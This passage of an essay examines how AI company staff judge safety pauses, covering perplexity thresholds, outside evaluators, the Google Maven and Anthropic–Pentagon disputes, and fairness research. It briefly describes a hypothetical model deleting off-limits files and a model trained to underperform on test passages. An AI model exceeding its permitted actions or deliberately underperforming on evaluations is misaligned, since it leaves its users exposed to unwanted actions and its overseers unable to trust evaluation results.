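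To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

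Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because a computer can calculate it. OpenAI's framework requires experts to decide how many hacked systems count as "many" and which ones were well defended. Two companies that measure perplexity on the same text with the same method should have no reason to disagree about the result.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at finishing tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

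This last objection is strong. The large run that OpenAI held back in August was a reinforcement learning run, so a limit on perplexity might not have stopped it.

Some of the gaming would be easy to prevent. Suppose two models give the same 100-word passage the same overall probability, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has one of 4, though neither predicts the passage better. Companies could fix this by measuring per character. It would be harder to catch a company that trained a model to do badly on the test passages while keeping its other skills.

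Altman, Brockman, Pachocki and Jared Kaplan were at least having this argument before any limit existed, when neither company had a product that a limit was blocking. But both companies could work out how their own models scored, so they could guess whom a given limit would stop first. The sales director in the hypothetical company couldn't make that guess when she accepted the rule about deleted files.

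### Who says that a threshold has been met

Even a well-chosen threshold leaves open how sure people must be that a model has reached it. Suppose OpenAI's experts thought on 6 August that Astra had a 30 percent chance of being Critical. Work would continue under a rule that applies only when a model is more likely than not to be Critical, but would stop under a rule that applies unless the chance is below 5 percent. By acting because it "cannot rule out" the danger, OpenAI put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to carry on, at least for work that didn't meet the new controls.

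OpenAI made that choice itself. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members work for the company, is supposed to use "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because its policy required outside review of its risk reports only in rare cases.

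Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's November agreements let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed set of subjects.

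Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner reports to an authority that can restrict what the bank does. METR can publish what it finds, but it can't stop a training run, and it needs the companies' permission to stay.

Publication could still help a lot when people dispute whether a threshold has been met. If assessors had been inside OpenAI in August, employees and outsiders might have learned from someone other than the company whether its largest run met the new requirements before it restarted. Instead, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December that its own tests supported the Critical rating, three months after OpenAI announced the rating and released the model.

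## Refusals justified by what the organization is for

A threshold commitment lets employees argue from a rule their company has already accepted. Without one, they can argue from the company's purpose that an organization like theirs shouldn't do the disputed work. Colleagues can then oppose a profitable contract without feeling disloyal, because they believe the people who signed it have strayed from that purpose.

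Two disputes over military AI involved arguments of this kind. Google's staff used one against their own managers in 2018 and won. Anthropic's managers used one against the US government in 2026. Employees of rival companies supported them, but Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. It has so far won one court case and lost another.

### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a program to interpret drone footage with AI, and Google became its partner. A year later, The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

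An employee could agree with that first sentence without knowing how accurate the software was or how many people a mistake might kill. The signers therefore avoided the argument over data that usually begins a framing contest. They also made it hard for managers to reassure them. Google had said in March that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", according to Global News. But software that only labels objects in a video can still help someone choose what to bomb, and the signers wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies.

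They also appealed to the company's own principles. In *We believe that Google should not be in the business of war*, as printed by South Asia Citizens Wire (2018), they cited Google's stated value that "every one of our users is trusting us" and called the contract a threat to the company's "core values". The Washington Times (2018) reported that they also invoked its motto, "Don't Be Evil."

The number of signatures later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 70,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in 18 signed. By comparison, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. A petition misses people who agree but won't sign a complaint about their employer, so support at Google may have been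 much wider. More than a dozen Google employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Asaro, who helped organize academics in support of the staff.

Google decided not to renew its work on Maven. On 7 June 2018 it published AI principles and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But Casilli (2018) pointed out in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that the company would still work with the military.

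Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, so the Pentagon still got its software. The staff succeeded if their aim was to keep Google out of the project, but they may have achieved very little if it was to protect people from drone strikes.

It is also unclear how much the appeal to purpose contributed. The signers warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent". An executive with no moral objection to the contract could have dropped it for that reason alone.

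### How long the pledge lasted

Google removed the pledge about weapons and surveillance from its public principles in February 2025. The pledge had lasted less than seven years, which was longer than Anthropic's promise to pause lasted.

In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement describes the models as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use.

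Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. This time managers kept the contract and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes the signers as writing that, as people who work on AI, they knew that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes." In the quoted lines, they argue from expertise about what could go wrong, whereas the 2018 letter began with what kind of company Google was. The older argument may have become harder to make after Google deleted the pledge, but the feeling behind it survived. A researcher at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, told Beatrice Nolan that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good".

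Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some employees hadn't even heard of the 2026 letter. Employees can't make much use of a shared purpose if they can't find out who shares it. Layoffs had also weakened their bargaining position, and Google could point to competitors that had accepted similar terms, so comparing the two letters doesn't clearly show how much the missing pledge hurt the employees' case.

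### Two exceptions in a military contract

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US military since June 2024. It prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

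In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them, and gave a separate reason for each exception. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them.

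Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either use, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*. In the government's account, the dispute was about who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, in a post reproduced in *Department of War*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argued more calmly in a court brief that decisions about war belong to accountable officials, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

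Officials also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote that the incident raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

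On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. He also said that military contractors could do no business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

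If Pentagon officials sincerely feared, as they said, that the software might fail during an operation, their decision to remove it was itself a safety intervention. The long removal period fits poorly with that fear, although abruptly removing software that people rely on is also dangerous. Amodei found it inconsistent that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to drop its limits, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

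### What the courts asked

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans. "The record is slim," she wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

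On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a broader law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. It accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic says its two exceptions never affected a mission. Both statements can be true, because Claude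 also has restrictions on other subjects.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

Employees care a great deal about the motive for a refusal when deciding whether to support it, but the D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's motive as irrelevant. The explanation that had persuaded many AI researchers therefore could not help the company there. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably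 grant it. By then the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### Support from competitors' staff

Anthropic's staff apparently supported their managers, but the public evidence of support comes mostly from competitors' employees. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked their leaders to refuse the same two uses. The Decoder reported an early count of 175 signers at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450, and by 10 March there were nearly 900.

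More than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) quotes their warning that punishing Anthropic would harm American "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

The letter did not stop either company from signing a contract. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, and Google followed about two months later. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its deal. Altman later apologized for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

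### Which words brought people in

All four methods of realignment, or changing a frame so that more people can support it, appear in these two campaigns.

| Words | Who used them | Method | Whom they might win over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "business of war" | Google staff, 2018 | Transforming | Colleagues who saw Maven as ordinary image analysis |
| "every one of our users is trusting us" | Google staff, 2018 | Amplifying | Colleagues who took the company's values seriously |
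| "ability to compete for talent" | Google staff, 2018 | Extending | Managers with no objection to military work |
| "democratic values" | Amodei, 2026 | Amplifying | Staff and members of the public worried about surveillance |
| "America's warfighters" | Anthropic, 2026 | Extending | The military and its supporters |
| "none of us know where the others stand" | Google and OpenAI staff, 2026 | Bridging | Employees of rival companies who already agreed |

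Bridging has the clearest evidence. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the signers wrote that the government was counting on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". They offered no new argument against surveillance or autonomous weapons. Signatures roughly quadrupled in about two weeks, which makes sense if most signers already agreed and only needed to learn that others did.

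The phrase "business of war" is harder to classify. It transformed the dispute if it led people who had seen Maven as a routine contract to see it as warfare, but it only amplified the beliefs of people who had opposed the project all along. The petition doesn't show which signers belonged to which group.

Anthropic tried hardest to extend its frame to the military. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company argued that using current models in autonomous weapons would endanger American troops as well as civilians. A week later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two sides had "much more in common" than differences, and he apologized for the tone of a leaked internal post. The next day the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude. Hegseth had already called his decision final, so a friendlier statement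 had little chance of changing it.

### Whether these were safety measures

Someone could object that both refusals were ethical or political and shouldn't be grouped with a postponed rocket launch. One test is whether the people refusing would change their minds if the technology worked perfectly.

Amodei objected that current systems were unreliable and offered to help the Pentagon improve them, so Anthropic might well agree to autonomous weapons if they became reliable. A commenter on the forum thread made the same point less admiringly, noting that Anthropic had no objection in principle to what he called "killbots". The weapons exception is therefore a safety measure in the ordinary sense, like refusing to fly with a doubtful seal.

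The surveillance exception fails this test, because a system that tracked everyone without error would be more oppressive than one that made mistakes. The Maven letter mostly fails it too, since more accurate targeting would hardly have satisfied a signer who thought Google shouldn't be in the business of war.

The comparison is still useful because in each case colleagues had to decide whether to back a costly refusal before they could see what it prevented. But it probably makes appeals to purpose look stronger than they would be in a dispute about a technical fault. Nobody at Google had to be persuaded that drones kill people, whereas in the invented case of the deleted files, the tester's colleagues doubt that the danger exists. Reminding them of the company's values won't establish whether the three failures were real. They may all agree that the company exists to make trustworthy software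 and still disagree about whether this model is trustworthy.

### When both sides claim the same purpose

OpenAI's directors and employees both appealed to the company's mission in 2023, and each side thought the other was betraying it. In 2026, Anthropic and Parnell likewise both appealed to the safety of American troops. Anthropic said that removing its limits would endanger "warfighters", and Parnell said that keeping them could put "warfighters at risk".

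Wanting to protect soldiers isn't enough to decide which side was right. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 10,000 urgent military tasks a restricted model wrongly refuses 20, while an unrestricted one completes them all but picks the wrong target in five. The better choice depends on what happens after each kind of error and whether a human would catch it in time. Neither side published this kind of information.

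Staff can reduce this ambiguity by getting the company to write down a more specific commitment. A manager can argue that helping to defend a democracy is consistent with "Don't Be Evil", but would have a much harder time arguing that a guided missile is consistent with a promise not to build AI for weapons. Google's employees won such a promise in 2018. When the company no longer wanted to be bound by it, managers could delete the promise rather than reinterpret it.

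## What staff accept as a fair decision

People who share a purpose can still resent a decision made for that purpose if they lose something by it and nobody has told them why. An engineer whose project stops for a month may lose a bonus, for example. Psychologists have studied how employees react to unfavorable decisions for decades, but mostly layoffs, pay cuts, smoking bans and drug tests. Applying their results to safety interventions is therefore partly guesswork.

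Staff distinguish between a fair outcome, a fair procedure and an adequate explanation. A manager who acts on a rumor and happens to stop the right project reaches a fair outcome by an unfair procedure. If she investigates carefully and then announces the halt in one sentence, the procedure is fair but the explanation is inadequate. *Justice at the millennium*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 183 studies, found that people who judge one of these favorably tend to judge the others favorably too, but that each judgment contributes separately to how fair they consider a decision. It also counted respectful treatment as a separate factor.

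In 1980, Leventhal and two colleagues proposed an influential set of rules for a fair procedure. According to the list in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (1996), decision-makers should be consistent, put self-interest aside, use accurate information, allow for corrections, take account of everyone affected and act ethically.

### A pay cut with two explanations

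A manufacturer in the American Midwest lost two large contracts and, instead of laying people off, cut pay by 15 percent at two of its plants for ten weeks. Greenberg (1990), in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, arranged for the two plants to hear different explanations, assigned at random. A third plant, unaffected by the lost contracts, kept its normal pay and served as a control.

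At Plant A, the company president met with workers for about 90 minutes. He told them that everyone there, including him, would take the same pay cut to avoid layoffs. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, said repeatedly how much he regretted the decision, and spent about an hour answering questions. At Plant B, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes. He blamed the lost contracts and said the cut would last ten weeks, but he did not apologize or go into detail. He offered to answer "one or two questions" before he caught a plane.

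Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools, supplies and other inventory that went missing each week for no known reason. The people who counted the inventory did not know what he expected to find.

| Plant | Workers at the start | Inventory missing during the pay cut | Resignations during the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full explanation) | 64 | 5.7% | 1 |
| B (brief explanation) | 53 | 8.9% | 12 |
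| C (no pay cut) | 66 | 3.7% | 0 |

The three plants had similar theft rates before the pay cut and after it ended. If Plant C shows how much theft would have occurred without the cut, the cut raised the theft rate by 5.2 percentage points at Plant B and 2 points at Plant A, so the fuller explanation at Plant A prevented about three-fifths of the increase. Twelve people resigned from Plant B, 23 percent of those still working there.

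Workers at Plant A rated their pay about as fair during the cut as before it, while at Plant B the average rating fell from 57 to 40 on a scale from 20 to 90. Theft also rose somewhat at Plant A, so either some workers there were angrier than they admitted, or a resentful minority had little effect on the average.

The vice president gave Plant B's workers a reason for their pay cut and an end date. They knew more about the cut than OpenAI's employees knew about Altman's dismissal when they read the board's statement, but that still wasn't enough for them to accept the cut as fair.

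Greenberg tested each explanation at only one plant, which is the study's main weakness. Plant B's workers may have been more inclined to steal for some local reason, as he acknowledges. The two meetings also differed in several ways, including the speaker's rank, so the figures can't separate the effects of the charts, the apology and the president's presence.

Greenberg later separated some of these factors in a laboratory. He paid people either fairly or too little for clerical work, and varied how soundly he had measured their performance and how considerately the experimenter treated them. They stole the most when he combined low pay with an unfair procedure. *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?* (Bobocel and Zdaniuk, 2005) reports that in his later experiments thorough information and considerate treatment each helped, and that their effects were additive.

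### Giving an explanation and giving an adequate one

Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, pooled 54 samples to test whether it helps to explain a decision and whether it helps if the explanation is adequate. They found strong effects on how fair people thought a decision was and on how they behaved afterward. Explanations made the most difference when the news was bad.

PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press article on the study, reports that employees are about 43 percent less likely to retaliate if they get an adequate explanation. The researchers counted complaints, anger, blame and stress as retaliation along with theft, so a company shouldn't expect theft to fall by that much.

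According to PLANSPONSOR, an inadequate explanation may be worse than none. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe two experiments that support this. In one, observers thought a diversity policy less fair when it came with a poor excuse than when it came with no explanation. In the other, people who received bad news with a polite message or apology that contained no real information were more likely to think somebody was manipulating them than people who received the bad news alone.

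The type of explanation also matters. In an excuse, a manager admits that the result is bad but denies responsibility, for example by blaming a lost contract. In a justification, she accepts responsibility but argues that the decision was right, or less harmful than it looks. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better. Shaw attributed this to the way people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what might have happened. A believable excuse shows them that nothing else was possible, whereas a justification leaves them to judge whether the goal was worth the harm.

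This is a problem for safety interventions, because most of them need a justification rather than an excuse. A manager who pauses a model could have let the work continue, so she is asking colleagues to agree that avoiding a possible harm is worth the delay. If a threshold commitment requires the pause, she is closer to having an excuse, because she can say the rule left her no choice, at least if somebody else wrote it.

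A manager who turns down a request would be unwise to invent an excuse. In one experiment that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, people imagined a manager turning down their request. When he shifted responsibility to others, they liked him better but thought him a weaker leader. *Explanations*, a later study of how companies answer customers after a failure, found that excuses and apologies satisfied people more than justifications did, but only when the explanation was good.

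### Why procedure matters most when the news is bad

Suppose, with invented figures, that employees rate their support for a decision out of 100. Those who gain from it give it 80 after a fair procedure and 75 after an unfair one. Those who lose from it give it 65 after a fair procedure and 30 after an unfair one. The fair procedure raises support by 5 points among the winners and 35 among the losers.

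Brockner and Wiesenfeld found this pattern in a review of 45 samples. They think it occurs because bad or unexpected news makes people look for reasons. An employee who gets the bonus she expected seldom asks how her manager set it. If she loses it, she wants to know why, whether it will happen again and what her employer thinks of her, and the procedure is some of the best evidence she has. *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (Brockner, Konovsky and colleagues, 1994) reports three studies of layoffs, with consistent results among people who had lost their jobs, people who had kept them and people who knew they would soon be leaving.

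The 45 samples are weaker evidence than they seem, because the studies Brockner and Wiesenfeld tabulated had all found a significant effect of this kind on at least one main measure. The count therefore can't show how often researchers looked for the effect and found nothing. The effect also may not appear between people of equal status or among people who are sure of their standing, according to *Casting Process–Outcome Interaction Effects Broadly*. So a founder trying to block another founder's project might get little credit for following a fair procedure.

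A fair procedure can also make bad news harder to take, because people who think the procedure was fair have more reason to blame themselves. Job applicants who got a convincing explanation for their rejection came away with less confidence in their abilities. *Making sense of procedural fairness* (Brockner, 2002) set out to explain when fairness reduces or increases the effect of a bad outcome. In a safety dispute, a fair procedure might lead most of the company to support a pause while making the engineers whose model failed feel worse about their work.

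### Five requirements for a safety intervention

These findings suggest that staff should be able to find five things in a safety intervention. None of the experiments involved halting dangerous work, so even the well-supported requirements are inferred from other kinds of decision.

| Requirement | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specific evidence | Data | Detailed explanations worked better than thin ones in several experiments |
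| A chance for the affected person to answer | Data | People accept decisions more readily when they have been able to present their side |
| Consistency with earlier cases | Some data | It is one of Leventhal's rules, and people accept decisions better when managers apply them consistently |
| A named decision-maker | Mostly inference | Employees who kept their jobs in a restructuring thought it fairer if they first heard about the layoffs from their own manager |
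| A stated condition for reversal | Inference | Leventhal's rules call for a way to correct a decision, which is similar but not the same |

The restructuring study examined who delivered the news, not who made the decision. Naming the decision-maker is still sensible because staff then know whom to question. Greenberg's pay-cut study doesn't support the last requirement, because workers at both plants knew when the cut would end.

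A manager who fears immediate harm may not have time to hear the affected person first. The manager could stop the work for two days, hear the objections during the halt, and then decide whether to extend it.

### Two announcements of the same pause

In the invented AI company, the tester's model deleted off-limits files in three of 400 trials. Suppose Karen Bell, the head of research, postpones its release and Paul Dunn, who leads the product team, objects. She could announce the delay in either of these ways.

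| Subject | Vague announcement | Adequate announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | "Out of an abundance of caution, the company has paused the new model." | "I, Karen Bell, have postponed the release of the new model. Testing will continue." |
| The evidence | "An internal review raised some concerns." | "In three of 400 trials it deleted files that its instructions had put off limits. The logs are on the shared drive." |
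| Objections | "We considered all perspectives." | "Paul Dunn told me on Tuesday that a faulty test caused one of the three deletions. He may be right." |
| Earlier cases | "Safety has always been our top priority." | "In March we held back the search tool over two deletions in 400 trials, so I would postpone this release even if only two count." |
| The cost | "We appreciate your patience." | "The sales team will lose its launch event, and I am sorry about that." |
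| How it ends | "We will share more when we can." | "We can release the model if a repaired version gets through 1,000 new trials without deleting an off-limits file. We will know by 12 June." |

The vague wording about the decision leaves staff unsure whom to ask and whether they may keep testing. Bell's version covers both points in two short sentences.

"Some concerns" could mean anything from a spelling mistake to a crime, so staff will guess. Some will think Bell is overreacting to three deletions in 400 trials, but they can check the logs and argue about the actual problem.

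Dunn knows whether anyone asked for his view. If nobody did, claiming to have considered all perspectives will do more damage than saying nothing once he tells his colleagues. Bell can admit that Dunn may be right, because the search tool comparison would still hold. She had to hear him out and check what the company did in March before she could write either line.

Calling safety a top priority appeals to a value that most staff share, but the sentence would fit any decision, including one to release the model. Thanking everyone for their patience is no better, since the vice president at Plant B also thanked his workers for bearing with the company. Bell names the people who lose something and apologizes to them, while still defending the delay. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a study of customer complaints in which an apology combined with a justification worked better than either alone.

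The condition for ending the pause has to be strict enough that a model that still deletes files is unlikely to meet it. If the model deletes files in 0.75 percent of trials, it has a 47 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a deletion (0.9925¹⁰⁰), but only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of completing 1,000. Even so, a model that deletes files once in 1,000 trials would pass Bell's 1,000-trial test 37 percent of the time, and at a million tasks a day it would delete files a thousand times daily. Bell should decide before the test whether she can accept that.

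Bell's announcement also gives her opponents more to attack, because they can dispute the logs, the comparison with the search tool or the number of trials. Nobody could refute an announcement that mentioned only "some concerns", but her supporters couldn't use it to persuade anyone.

Even a good announcement depends on whether staff already trust their managers. When a hospital gave its nurses more responsibility, researchers found that the nurses were more likely to believe management's explanation if they trusted management and if their coworkers believed it. Bell would therefore do well to take questions in person and to brief the engineers others go to for advice.

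### What a company can't disclose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld ask why managers so often neglect fair treatment when it costs little compared with severance pay. Drawing on the psychologist Robert Folger, they suggest that managers fear the information they share will be used against the company in court. Managers may also keep their distance to avoid feeling guilty, so they can cite "legal reasons" when they are actually embarrassed.

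Dismissing a leader carries more legal risk than pausing a model, because the leader can sue. A board that can't publish its allegations can still put them to the leader privately and hear the answer. It can also tell staff what kind of conduct is at issue, who examined the evidence and when an outside investigator will report. The investigator should have to say whether the allegations are true. The published summary of WilmerHale's review for OpenAI did not include such a finding.

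Confidential sources are a harder problem, because the details that make an allegation convincing may reveal who made it. The best protection is to find evidence that several people could have supplied. If four executives attended the meeting where a leader made a false statement, quoting the statement doesn't reveal which of them reported it. If only one person could have supplied the evidence, she would face the consequences of being identified, so the board has to get her consent, use other evidence or accept a weaker explanation.

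Security is more a reason to withhold the details of a fault than to hide that the fault exists. Bell can publish how often the model deleted files without explaining how to make it do so, and let the security team check the withheld details. If even the rate would help an attacker, a company can publish a hash of the evidence now and the evidence itself later, as Anthropic did with the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

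In each case, admitting the gap is probably better than filling it with reassuring phrases. Bell might write, "I am leaving out how to trigger the fault, and the security team has seen the full report." This advice is an inference, because the experiments compared empty courtesies with silence and not with an open refusal to explain.

### When a good explanation helps a bad decision

Workers at Plant A and Plant B both took a 15 percent pay cut. Those at Plant A stole less and stayed in their jobs because of how the company treated them, and they might have done so even if the cut had been unnecessary.

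Brockner and Wiesenfeld warn that managers could misuse fair procedures in this way, and note that the research doesn't address whether anyone should make an unpopular decision at all. In *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*, Brockner, Fishman and colleagues found that the fairness of a procedure affected how far employees held an authority responsible for a bad outcome. A manager who follows a fair procedure may therefore get less blame for a mistake.

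The danger applies to ending a pause as well as starting one. A chief executive who wants to release a risky model can name himself as the decision-maker, apologize for the disruption and answer questions. Staff may be satisfied even though the model is as dangerous as before.

But some parts of an adequate explanation suit a bad decision better than other parts do, and courtesy suits any decision. Brockner and Wiesenfeld repeat a story that when Winston Churchill's countrymen criticized him for declaring war on Japan so politely, he replied that "when you have to kill a man, it costs nothing to be polite."

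Specific evidence is riskier for someone with a weak case, because colleagues can check it. Thiokol's managers would have found it harder to recommend launching Challenger if they'd had to list the temperature and O-ring damage for every earlier flight.

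## Money, threats to leave and formal power as rival explanations

A skeptic could accept that thorough explanations calm people down but deny that they determine who wins. On this view, people back whichever side serves their interests, the more powerful side wins, and everyone then describes the result in whatever terms sound best. If so, OpenAI's directors would have lost in November 2023 even if they had published all 52 pages of Sutskever's memo.

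### What OpenAI's staff stood to lose

When the directors dismissed Altman, employees were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. According to The Information, the deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put it at risk. At that price, an employee who held one ten-thousandth of the company had a stake worth $8.6 million. By Monday, employees could also leave for Microsoft, which had hired Altman and offered jobs to his colleagues.

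Investors wanted Altman back too. Bloomberg reported that Thrive and Microsoft, which had agreed to put $10 billion into OpenAI, were seeking his return. The Information also named the investment firms Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital. None of them could outvote the nonprofit's directors, but OpenAI depended on outsiders for money and computing power, and the directors had no major investor on their side. Altman came back, and the share sale went ahead.

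Employees can sometimes protect their stake in a company by threatening to quit, even if carrying out the threat would destroy it. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if Altman returns and nothing if the company collapses. She thinks they would keep 30 percent of their value under new leadership, and that a mass threat to quit has a 60 percent chance of bringing him back but would otherwise end in collapse. The expected value of her shares is then $300,000 if the staff accept the dismissal and $600,000 if they make the threat. But if she thinks the shares would keep 80 percent of their value without Altman, accepting the dismissal leaves her with $800,000, so she does better if the staff don't make the threat.

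She wants money in both cases. Her choice depends on how she expects OpenAI to do without Altman, and so partly on whether she thinks the four directors staged an amateurish coup or removed a dishonest boss. Sarah Kaplan's argument that people need a frame to work out their interests seems right here. The skeptic can reply that investors had backed Altman so visibly that hardly anyone would have expected the company to do well without him, whatever the directors said.

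A few resignations are hard to attribute to Microsoft's offer. Jakub Pachocki, then OpenAI's director of research, and the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor resigned on the day of the dismissal, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. With their reputations, they could expect other offers, so they weren't risking their careers, but they left without knowing what would happen to their shares.

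In one meeting, the executives also gave the directors 30 minutes to explain why they had fired Altman or resign, and said the management team would quit if they did neither, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Executives who cared only about the share sale would have had no reason to ask for an explanation, unless they expected the directors to refuse and wanted to make them look at fault.

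By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. Nobody who signed the staff letter could have known that, so the later valuation is not evidence of their motives.

### Signing to save the company

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, on a team that tried to prepare the world for superhuman AI. She signed the letter calling for Altman's return. The Mendocino Voice reported that on 7 May 2026 Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit.

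She told the jury that she signed the letter only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Business Insider's report, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". So she wanted to avoid what Microsoft was offering, which would have been an attraction if money explained the letter.

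Campbell had reason to play down any past support for Altman. She left OpenAI because she believed it was abandoning its commitment to safety, and she was testifying for Musk, who was suing it. But she also said that Musk's AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, which did not help the lawyers who had called her.

Sutskever gave much the same reason for signing, and Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Khaleej Times reported. Money may also have been a motive, since saving the company also saved the value of its shares. But these accounts show that people could sign without believing the directors had been wrong about Altman.

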